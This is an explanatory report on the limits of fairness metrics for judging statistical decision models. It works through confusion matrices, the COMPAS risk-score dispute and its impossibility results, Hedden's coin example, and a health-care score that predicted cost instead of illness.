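# The limits of fairness metrics and protected-attribute lists in judging whether a model is ethical

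## What fairness metrics, debiasing and model explanations are

Banks, employers, courts and welfare offices use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, bail or a visit from an investigator. These models learn from records of past cases to make predictions about new people, such as the chance that an applicant will fail to repay. The predictions can put some groups at a disadvantage, so researchers have devised fairness metrics, which are numbers that compare a model's outcomes or errors between groups, or between similar individuals. The groups usually come from a list of protected attributes, the characteristics on which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. These lists differ; the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, for example, names race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, but not disability, which other US laws protect.

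Organisations often present a table of such metrics as evidence that a model is ethical. In the *Classification* chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) trace close relatives of today's metrics to research on educational testing in the 1960s and 1970s.

### Counting one model's errors

For concreteness, take an invented lender with 100 applicants, 20 of whom would default and 80 of whom would repay. (No real lender learns what a refused applicant would have done; the example pretends otherwise.) The lender's model flags 24 of them as too risky. Sorting everyone by prediction and by truth gives a table called a confusion matrix:

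| | Would default (20) | Would repay (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags (24) | 16 true positives | 8 false positives |
| Model does not flag (76) | 4 false negatives | 72 true negatives |

"Positive" means only that the model flagged the applicant, which here counts against them. Some papers instead use the word for the good outcome, repaying, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative.

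The selection rate is the share of all applicants whom the model flags, here 24 of 100, or 24%. The true positive rate is the share of actual defaulters it flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of applicants who would have repaid but are flagged, 8 of 80, or 10%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged applicants who would have repaid, 8 of 24, or 33%. The lender can say that it refuses one in ten applicants who would have repaid, and a critic can say that one in three refusals is a mistake. Both are right, because they divide the same 8 people by different totals. The base rate is the share of applicants who would default, 20% in this group, and it doesn't depend on the model.

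### Comparing groups

Ŷ = 1 means the model flags someone, Y = 1 means that person would default, R is the risk score the flag is based on, and A is the person's group. The vertical bar means "given".

Statistical parity is the condition that the model flags every group at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), for all groups a and b.

Statistical parity rests on the moral idea that all groups have an equal claim to whatever the decision hands out, but it constrains the decision very little. Suppose a second group of 100 applicants also contains 20 future defaulters, but the lender has hardly any data on such people and its model flags 24 of them more or less at random. About 5 of the 24 will be defaulters and 19 will not. Both groups have a selection rate of 24%, so statistical parity holds. Yet the false positive rate is 10% in the first group and about 24% in the second,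 and some 15 people in the second group receive loans they will default on. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) collects cases in which parity holds while the treatment of individuals is "blatantly unfair". Barocas and colleagues also worry that an employer that hires carelessly from one group will later see those hires do worse, giving the group a bad record through no fault of its own.

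Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds as a remedy. It requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The concern here is whom the model's mistakes harm. A person who would repay should run the same risk of refusal whatever their group. A weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only people with the good outcome, which for this lender means equal false positive rates. Critics answer that when base rates differ, even the best possible predictor will usually have unequal error rates, so forcing them to match can make the model worse for some group than it needs to be. At worst, this closes the gap by harming the better-off group without helping anyone else, which is known as levelling down.

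Calibration starts from the score. Among people with the same score, the same share should turn out to default in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b), for every score r.

A calibrated risk rating of 7 out of 10 means the same thing "whoever you are", in the words of lecture notes from the University of Toronto, so a loan officer has no reason to adjust it by race. But calibration is a fairly undemanding test. Ordinary training tends to produce it, at least where the data let the model detect group membership, so requiring it may change very little. When base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot satisfy both calibration and equalized odds except in special cases. This conflict is the mathematical core of the COMPAS dispute.

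Two other definitions concern individuals. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed, requires that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar predictions. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues defined in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had they belonged to another group, with everything that group membership causes changed too. Individual fairness needs a measure of who counts as similar, and counterfactual fairness needs a causal model of how race or sex shapes the rest of a person's record, neither of which any dataset supplies. The group metrics require knowing which group each person belongs to, but *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that privacy law and people's reluctance to disclose often leave that information missing.

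### Debiasing

Debiasing means changing a model, its inputs or its outputs to shrink a measured gap. The most obvious method is to delete race or sex from the data, but this often fails because other features act as proxies, carrying information about the attribute without naming it. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges owners of red cars more because aggressive drivers like red cars. If members of one race also favour red cars but drive no more dangerously than anyone else, they overpay, even though the insurer never looked at race. In the simple linear version of this example, *adding* race to the model removes the unfairness. Weak proxies can also combine into a strong one. For example, a visit to Pinterest is only weak evidence of a person's sex, but a whole browsing history can reveal it quite accurately.

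Less naive methods act at different points:

- Data: engineers transform the features before training so that they carry as little information about the group as possible.
- Training: engineers add a fairness condition to the objective the model optimises, which can preserve the most accuracy but requires access to the training process.
- Thresholds: the organisation leaves the model alone and moves the score at which it says no, often to a different point for each group.
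- Instructions, for language models: the user tells the model in plain words to disregard race or sex.
- Internal activity, also for language models: researchers look for the pattern in the network's internal numbers that tracks a group, and suppress it while the model runs.

Threshold changes work on any model that produces a score, and the usual objection to them is that they openly treat people differently by group. Their effects also depend heavily on the choice of metric. Barocas and colleagues analysed Federal Reserve data from 2003 on the credit scores of about 174,000 Americans, assuming that a bad loan costs a lender six times what a good one earns. With thresholds set purely for profit, the share of reliable payers whom the lender would approve was twice as high among Asian as among Black applicants. When approval rates were equalised instead, the share of *unreliable* payers whom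 the lender would approve was more than three times as high among Black as among Asian applicants. A bad loan hurts the borrower too, so it is not obvious that equalising approval rates helps Black applicants.

### Two kinds of explanation

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant and gives her this explanation. Everyone starts with 10 risk points. Her two late payments added 15 each, a credit card balance close to its limit added 20, and eight years in the same job took off 15. Her total is 45, and the lender refuses anyone above 40.

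If the model really is that sum, it is interpretable, meaning simple enough for a person to see how each feature changes the prediction. The applicant can check the arithmetic and see that with one fewer late payment she would have scored 30 and got the loan. If one of the late payments was a clerical error, she knows what to dispute.

The lender could give her the same list of contributions if the model were a neural network that nobody can interpret. A separate method would then produce the list by estimating how the network behaves. This is called a post-hoc explanation, and it may not match how the model works. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that some mismatch is unavoidable, because if the explanation reproduced the model perfectly, the lender could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees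 with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one in ten applicants, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is wrong.

Two models can make the same predictions from different features, so a post-hoc explanation can be wrong even when its predictions closely match the network's. If income and neighbourhood are correlated in the data, the explanation might attribute a rejected application to income when the network relied on neighbourhood, or the reverse. It can therefore hide an objectionable reason or give one that the network didn't use.

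Rudin recommends interpretable models for serious decisions and reports that, on tabular data with meaningful features, they usually predict about as well as complex ones. Her advice seems right for lending, but it helps much less with language models, because nobody has a readable points table that could do the same job. In either case, explanations matter to ethics only if someone judges them. In this report, qualitative review means that people read a model's explanations, features and purpose and decide whether its reasons are acceptable.

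### Five questions in one

Whether a model is ethical depends on at least five questions: whether its purpose is acceptable, whether it predicts the right thing, whether its errors are distributed fairly, whether its reasons are acceptable, and whether people can contest it. Fairness metrics directly address only whether errors and outcomes are distributed fairly. Much of the rest falls under legitimacy, the term that *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the same textbook, uses for whether anyone should be using such a system at all.

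In the chapter's view, purpose comes first, because arguing about fair shares inside an unjust institution wastes time and may lend the institution credibility. Making facial analysis equally accurate across races does not address the objection to using it for oppression. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, makes the point with courts that jail defendants before trial on a prediction of future crime. Removing every racial disparity would not settle whether a state may lock people up for what they have not yet done. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, find that this question of entitlement has received little attention compared with the large literature on fair decisions.

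A model learns to predict a recorded quantity, called its target variable, which may not be what its users want to know. A college that wants promising students may predict their grades instead, and so favour applicants who will choose easy courses. Police forces use arrests as a measure of crime, though many crimes lead to no arrest and officers choose whom to arrest. Equalized odds and calibration also take Y from the recorded data, so if the record is skewed, a model can pass either test while predicting the wrong thing.

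Metrics are the right tool for measuring errors, and they have done some good. Narayanan credits public scrutiny of disparities with a few real fixes, including Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener. But he considers metrics "at best diagnostics", signs that something may be wrong with the wider decision process. Metrics also cover only the groups someone thought to compare. A lender's figures may look fine for women and for people over 50 even if women over 50, an intersectional subgroup, fare badly.

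Group metrics don't assess a model's reasons, because they use only predictions, outcomes and group labels. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations which seem to call for different verdicts on fairness can produce identical statistics of this kind, so no test based on them can tell the situations apart. Narayanan describes Retorio, a tool for assessing job candidates on video, which gave much higher scores to the same recording after testers digitally added a bookshelf behind the speaker. If men and women own bookshelves at the same rate, this absurd effect need not create a gap between their scores. A reason can also be unacceptable even if it is predictive. Many US states restrict car insurers from raising prices after a death in the customer's family, even where bereavement predicts claims.

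People need a procedure to contest a decision, and an automated system may have removed the one that existed. An applicant who could have told a loan officer about a mistake in her credit file may have nowhere to report it on an online form. One system for allocating home carers included a question about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that a client had none because the client was an amputee. Metrics that compare groups don't detect the lack of an appeal procedure, because the groups are equal in this respect if nobody can appeal.

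### What evaluators usually measure

Published evaluation methods mostly address the question about errors. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of ethical principles from 257 computing papers, in a search that ran to August 2023. Fairness accounted for 46.4% of the measures, followed by transparency (21.1%), privacy (14.2%) and trust (10.6%), while very few measures addressed principles such as dignity and responsibility. Of the fairness measures, 87.5% assessed the model or its output. Only 26.9% of all the measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed where to set the threshold. The reviewers found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users later experienced.

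The review's search ended before much of the recent work on language models. Because the review collected measures, it left out written impact assessments, where one would expect to find discussion of purpose. It therefore does not prove that nobody asks the other questions.

Checklists are the common alternative to numerical metrics, and they can include any requirement, such as contestability, which Australia's published AI principles list by name. But Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, observe that most checklist items are yes-or-no questions. A developer can tick "yes" for having an appeals process even if no applicant has ever been able to use it. Zhou and Chen propose using assurance cases, as aviation and other safety-critical industries do. An assurance case is a written claim about the system, with the argument and evidence for it, which ethics experts or regulators then check.

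## The COMPAS dispute over what a fair risk score is

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Many American courts use it, for example to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Its maker, Northpointe (since renamed Equivant), bases the scores on a questionnaire that asks about past arrests, work, housing, drug use, personality and friends who have broken the law, but not about race.

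In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe denied this, and each side could support its case with the same data. Within a year, researchers had proved that no realistic score could have met both sides' standards of fairness.

### The figures on each side

ProPublica's original story, *Machine Bias*, drew on records from Broward County, Florida, and a companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains the method. The reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept only the pretrial cases, and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. They counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a reoffender. Scores run from 1 to 10, and they treated a score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high risk, as a flag.

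| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders the tool did not flag. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffended. It equals one minus the false discovery rate.

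ProPublica objected that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk (45% against 23%). The opposite error favoured white defendants, since 48% of white reoffenders had received a low score, against 28% of Black reoffenders.

Northpointe's defence rests on the bottom row. Roughly six in ten flagged people in either group went on to reoffend, so a judge who sees a flag should draw about the same conclusion whatever the defendant's race. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp supported Northpointe with a related finding that COMPAS was well calibrated by race.

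Some critics also objected that ProPublica's threshold for a flag was too low, but the disparity in false flags remained at a higher one. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged.

### Deriving the conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the pattern with a short piece of algebra. Take a group of N defendants with base rate p, and write TPR for the true positive rate. The group contains pN reoffenders, so the tool produces TPR × pN correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. (With a PPV of 90%, that is one wrong flag for every nine correct ones.) The number of false positives is therefore TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

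FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose two groups have the same PPV but different base rates. The first factor on the right differs between them and the second does not, so the groups cannot have both the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate unless the tool's flags are never wrong.

In Broward County the first factor was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, which by itself would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than white reoffenders (72% against 52%), which multiplied that ratio by another 1.4. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants reduced the final ratio to 1.9. So the difference in base rates made some imbalance unavoidable if flags were to be equally predictive for both races, but it did not make this particular imbalance unavoidable.

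Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, gives an invented example with rounder numbers. A parole board uses a model to assess 600 white and 200 Black prisoners:

| | White prisoners (600) | Black prisoners (200) |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 270 | 90 |
| False positives | 30 | 10 |
| False negatives | 20 | 50 |
| True negatives | 280 | 50 |

The model flags half of each group, so statistical parity holds. PPV is 270/300 for white prisoners and 90/100 for Black prisoners, which is 90% in both cases. But the false positive rate is 30/310, or 9.7%, for white prisoners and 10/60, or 16.7%, for Black prisoners. The model flags 93% of white reoffenders and only 64% of Black reoffenders. A company could cite only the parity and PPV results and say that its model treats the races alike.

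The base rates are 48% and 70%, and with them the identity reproduces both false positive rates:

White: (290/310) × (30/270) × (270/290) = 9.7%

Black: (140/60) × (10/90) × (90/140) = 16.7%

It also shows the tradeoff in closing the gap. If the model lowered the Black false positive rate to 9.7% while keeping PPV at 90%, it would catch only 37% of Black reoffenders. To catch 93% of them at the same PPV, it would have to flag 24% of the Black prisoners who would not reoffend.

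The same identity helps to estimate the effect of a mistake in ProPublica's data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing error had left too many reoffenders in the two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each concerns only people with the same outcome, so ProPublica's central finding still holds. But the correction does lower PPV. With the corrected base rate, the identity gives a PPV of about 52% for all defendants together, down from the 61% that ProPublica published, which means that nearly half of the flags were wrong.

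### The impossibility theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a counterpart for scores that express a probability. They asked for three things:

- Calibration within each group: of the people with a score of 0.3, 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
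- Reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The last two conditions extend equalized odds from flags to scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof is brief. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. By the second and third conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. The average score in a group with base rate p is then (1 − p)x + py. Calibration requires this average to equal p, because scores that mean what they say must add up to the number of reoffenders. Rearranging gives

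x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If the two groups have different base rates, p/(1 − p) differs between them while x and y stay the same. That can only happen when y = 1 and x = 0, which means every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

Neither exception helps much in practice. Nobody predicts crime perfectly, and even when base rates are equal, a score can still fail to meet all three conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's hunches as well as to software, and replacing COMPAS with human judgement would not remove the conflict.

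### Whether unequal error rates show unfairness

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that equal error rates were never a good test of fairness, so little is lost by giving them up. They therefore disagree with the common reading of the theorem, that every score must be unfair in some way.

Suppose every defendant has either a 10% or a 50% chance of reoffending, a risk score gets these chances exactly right, and a judge detains everyone whose score is above 25%. The 50% category includes 20 of the 100 defendants in group A and 50 of the 100 in group B. Among those who would not have reoffended, the judge detains 10 of 82 in group A (12%) and 25 of 70 in group B (36%). The false positive rate is about three times as high in group B, even though the judge applied the same threshold to everyone and made no mistake about anyone's risk.

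Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a judge holds two groups to the same standard depends on decisions about defendants at the margin, close to the threshold. Error rates also depend on how many defendants are far from the threshold, which varies with each group's distribution of risk.

Corbett-Davies and Goel then estimated what equal false positive rates would require in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They assumed that the right policy was to detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates was to detain white defendants from a risk of 17% and Black defendants from 31%. (One sentence in the 2018 text attaches these figures to the opposite groups, but the rest of the argument only makes sense this way round.) Courts would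 then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. Since most violent offenders know their victims, the extra crime would fall largely on Black communities, and both groups could end up worse off.

This is a good argument against treating every gap in error rates as proof of bias, but it's a weaker defence of COMPAS, because it depends on scores that track real risk and the data record arrests rather than offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, especially drug use, so they prefer to predict arrests for violent crime. ProPublica's story centred on the score for any new offence, including ones as minor as driving with an expired licence. Some of the 12-point difference in base rates may therefore reflect where police looked for crime, and neither PPV nor calibration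 can show how much.

A Black defendant who would not have reoffended might also reply that a uniform threshold is little comfort to him when harmless members of his group go to jail more often.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also don't think calibration is enough to make a score fair. They describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants, in a city where Black people live mostly in postcodes with high default rates. The bank scores applicants by postcode alone and ignores their incomes and credit histories. If Black and white residents of the same postcode default equally often, the scores are perfectly calibrated by race, but the bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy Black applicants. American banks practised something close to this, called redlining, before it became illegal.

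Calibration also depends on which groups one checks. In Broward County, COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men, and women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. Northpointe sells a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. A judge therefore could not interpret a 7 correctly without considering the defendant's sex, even though the score meant roughly the same thing for Black and white defendants.

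### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Hedden takes the argument further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He lists eleven statistical conditions that people have proposed as requirements of fairness, including equal false positive rates, equal PPV and statistical parity, and argues that none of them, except perhaps calibration, is necessary.

He describes a prediction that is obviously fair and then checks which conditions it violates. Each person in two rooms holds a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses the labeled chance as the risk score and predicts heads if it is above one half. Nobody could do better, and the predictor never considers which room a person is in.

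Say that room A contains 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins, while room B contains 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. Each room should produce 10 heads from 20 coins, so the base rates are equal. The expected results still differ:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
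| PPV | 75% | 60% |

Calibration is the only fairness criterion the predictor meets. The people in room B have no grounds for complaint, because their coins are harder to predict. If a perfectly fair predictor can fail a test, then failing that test is not what makes a predictor unfair.

Hedden's argument is hard to fault as logic, but two limits matter in practice. He allows that violating a fairness criterion may still be evidence of unfairness, which is usually what an auditor is looking for. He also confines the claim to predictions, and a perfectly fair prediction can contribute to a cruel or unjust decision.

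Others doubt that the coin example applies to people. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. The label on a coin describes that coin, but a defendant's score comes from the records of other people who resemble him on paper, and he may reasonably object to bearing the consequences of their behaviour. This seems to be the right objection to raise, because no label shows a defendant's true risk. It is less clear whether the objection reinstates equal false positive rates in particular as a requirement.

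### What happens to people with high scores

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects that both sides of the COMPAS dispute looked only at the moment a defendant is scored and asked whether like cases were treated alike. Green calls this formal algorithmic fairness. A college that judges all applicants by the same grades and test scores is fair in this sense, even if Black applicants went to much worse schools. Its admissions will then reproduce the inequality between the schools.

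His alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, focuses reform on what happens before and after scoring. Governments can reduce the social inequalities that make base rates differ and the harm that follows from an unfavourable score.

Chouldechova's paper gives a formula for how unequal error rates lead to unequal penalties. If a flag brings a fixed extra penalty, the average difference in penalty between the two groups, among people who would not reoffend, is that extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a COMPAS flag meant 30 more days in jail, the gap of about 21 percentage points would mean that Black defendants who would not reoffend spent an average of 6.4 more days in jail than their white counterparts. If it meant two more days, the difference would be about ten hours. A high score can even be a benefit where a flag brings help, as Chouldechova notes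 of a tool that federal courts use to plan supervision after conviction.

Green describes this as an escape from the impossibility result. The theorem still applies to any score that a court keeps using, but less depends on that score. A judge deciding bail also cannot carry out the upstream half. Still, Green identifies a question that ProPublica and Northpointe left out when they argued about how to distribute wrongful detentions. Their figures do not show whether a prediction can justify detention at all. He also warns that the most direct technical remedy may be illegal, because American antidiscrimination law would generally bar giving up equal predictive value in favour of another measure.

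### When a metric is justified, and what happens when it becomes a target

Officials who want to use a score have to choose among the metrics, as officials in Amsterdam later did for a welfare-fraud model, and they need a moral reason for their choice. One rule Leben discusses is to equalise false positive rates when a model is used to decide punishments, because false positives lead to undeserved punishment. When the model is used to decide who gets help, the rule is to equalise false negative rates. He objects that the rule permits any disparity between races in how often dangerous prisoners go free, and that it ignores the harm those prisoners do to the public.

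Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) offer a more general framework in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* They argue that whether a metric is justified depends on what caused the inequality, how the decision affects the people subject to it, and what those people are entitled to. An inequality can arise because people had unequal chances to develop an ability, because the records measure that ability unequally, or because the model turns equal records into unequal predictions.

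In one lending example, clerks forgive men's late payments more readily than women's, so the records make women look like worse borrowers than they are. Equal approval rates might be a reasonable correction if men and women repay equally well. If the difference in repayment is real, equal approval rates would put more women into loans they cannot repay. The two cases can look identical in the dataset, so someone has to find out how the lender kept its records.

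Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure, even a well-chosen one, tends to lose its value when people adopt it as a target. Weerts and colleagues argue that fairness metrics are especially prone to this, because each is a crude stand-in for a moral idea and engineers can improve the number in many ways without serving the idea.

Using the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants worse until the false positive rates of the two races matched. They did this by pooling low-risk and high-risk people and giving everyone in the pool its average score. The chance that a randomly chosen Black reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen Black defendant who did not reoffend fell from 76% to 57%, where 50% would be random guessing. The model now passed the fairness test, even though luck largely determined which Black defendants it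 would send to jail.

Police could also lower the Black false positive rate without any change to the model. If they began arresting many more Black people for minor drug offences, and judges released these people as low-risk, the rate would fall because its denominator, the number of Black defendants who do not reoffend, would grow. The metric would improve even though the policy harmed Black residents.

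In medicine, equalizing error rates can cause physical harm. Weerts and colleagues imagine a model that picks patients for a preventive treatment with severe side effects and works better for one group than for another. Hardt and colleagues' method for equalized odds adjusts a finished model, if necessary by making some decisions at random. It could match the error rates by overriding correct predictions in the better-served group, so that some healthy patients there got the side effects and some sick ones went without treatment. An audit that measured only the gap in error rates would count this levelling down as a success.

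### How people judge the gaps

Weerts and colleagues hold that the cause of a gap matters morally. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people with some technical knowledge agree. The 85 participants read about a hospital system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". Each of the 28 questions paired a statement about how accurate a model was when trained on each race separately with a statement about how much data the hospital had for each race. There were seven accuracy statements and four data statements.

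Participants then rated the fairness of three final models from 1 to 7. In one question, the separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B, and the hospital had three times as much data for Race A. The first final model was 88% accurate for both races, the second was 83% for both, and the third kept the original 88% and 78%.

Participants preferred options with equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate, and favoured the first option when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed by 10 points, participants gave the highest average rating to the third option, which preserved the gap. Its lead over the second option was statistically significant, but its lead over the first was less certain.

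The amount of data also affected the ratings. When there was less data on the race with less accurate predictions, participants' ratings of the three options did not differ significantly, perhaps because they suspected that poor data collection was to blame. When there was more data on that race, so that a lack of data could not explain the gap, they rated the gap-preserving option significantly higher in three of four comparisons.

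Participants' preference for the third option over the first is odd. In the 88% and 78% question, the first option is better for Race B and no worse for Race A, so it involves no levelling down. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on the original accuracies and judged each option by how far it departed from them. Participants may also have doubted that such an improvement was possible, in which case their answers reflected realism as much as fairness.

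The study is narrow. Tong and colleagues recruited through a university's electrical engineering and computer science mailing lists, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups on data science. Of the 380 people who began the survey, only 85 finished it and passed the quality checks. Participants saw overall accuracy but not base rates or false positive rates, and no one in the scenario faced jail. The study is evidence that people who understand the basics of machine learning don't automatically equate fairness with parity, but defendants in Broward County might have answered differently.

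## The American health-care score that predicted cost instead of illness

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which errors to compare, but both judged the predictions against arrests. They had little choice, because nobody has a complete record of crime. The maker of a widely used American health-care score could have trained it to predict illness, but trained it to predict what patients would cost instead. As a result, the score ranked sick Black patients below healthier white ones while passing a standard test of racial fairness.

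Hospitals and insurers use such scores to choose patients for high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, examined one of the largest. Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial score works, but this team had the score's inputs, its outputs, the quantity it was built to predict and the patients' medical records.

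The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward for its programme anyone who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

### How an accurate prediction produced a bad ranking

The score used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict total medical spending in the next year. It was close to calibrated for spending, meaning that Black and white patients with similar scores went on to cost about the same. At the median score, Black patients cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

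Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared people with the same specific illnesses, the difference was still $1,144. Lack of insurance can't explain the gap, because everyone in the sample was insured. Other research suggests that the causes include difficulty reaching a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

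If equally ill Black patients cost less, a Black patient is usually sicker than a white patient with the same expected cost. Ranking people by expected cost treats these two as equals, and it places a Black patient below a white patient who is slightly less sick. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because the racial gap was in the costs themselves.

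To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is a better guide to the size of the problem than to what a repaired model would do, because the simulation used illness recorded during the year the score was trying to predict.

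Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample, and even before the correction the hospital selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. An auditor who checked statistical parity could have concluded that the score favoured Black patients. Enforcing parity would have cut their share of the places to about 12%.

### Passing every test on the wrong target

In an invented example, two groups each have 100 patients, 20 of whom will have high costs next year. In each group, a model flags 20 patients for extra help, and 15 of them turn out to have high costs. In group A, which has good access to care, the 20 high-cost patients are also the only seriously ill ones. In group B, 40 patients are seriously ill, but only half of them get enough treatment to have high costs. The 20 patients flagged in group B are 15 of these high-cost patients, 3 seriously ill patients with low costs, and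 2 who are not seriously ill.

| | A, judged by cost | B, judged by cost | A, judged by illness | B, judged by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 6% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Unflagged patients who have the outcome | 6% | 6% | 6% | 28% |

The model satisfies statistical parity, equalized odds and calibration at once when the outcome is cost (counting "flagged" and "not flagged" as its two scores). The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because the recorded base rates are equal. If the outcome is illness instead, only the selection rates still match, because they don't depend on the outcome. The model misses 22 of the 40 seriously ill patients in group B and 5 of the 20 in group A.

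A flag here brings help, so the lower false positive rate and higher predictive value in group B mean that its patients had to be sicker to get that help, even though both figures might look like advantages. An engineer who tried to debias this model using the cost data would find no gap between the groups.

### Measurement validity

Social scientists have long worried about whether a recorded quantity represents what it is meant to. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies social scientists' methods to computer models. A construct is an idea that nobody can observe directly, such as a patient's need for care. Its operationalization is the recorded quantity that stands in for it, such as spending. The paper traces many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature to mismatches between the two.

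They describe seven aspects of validity, several of which apply to the health score. Content validity concerns whether the quantity captures the construct and nothing else. Spending falls short because it reflects access to care as well as health. Predictive validity concerns whether the quantity predicts other things that should be related to the construct, such as blood pressure readings. This differs from a model's ordinary accuracy, which is only how well it predicts the recorded target for new people.

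Convergent validity, or agreement with other measures of the same construct, can be falsely reassuring. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also use arrests to stand for crime. In health care, the Society of Actuaries similarly evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including the one in this case, by how well they predicted cost. A good result could not have shown that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

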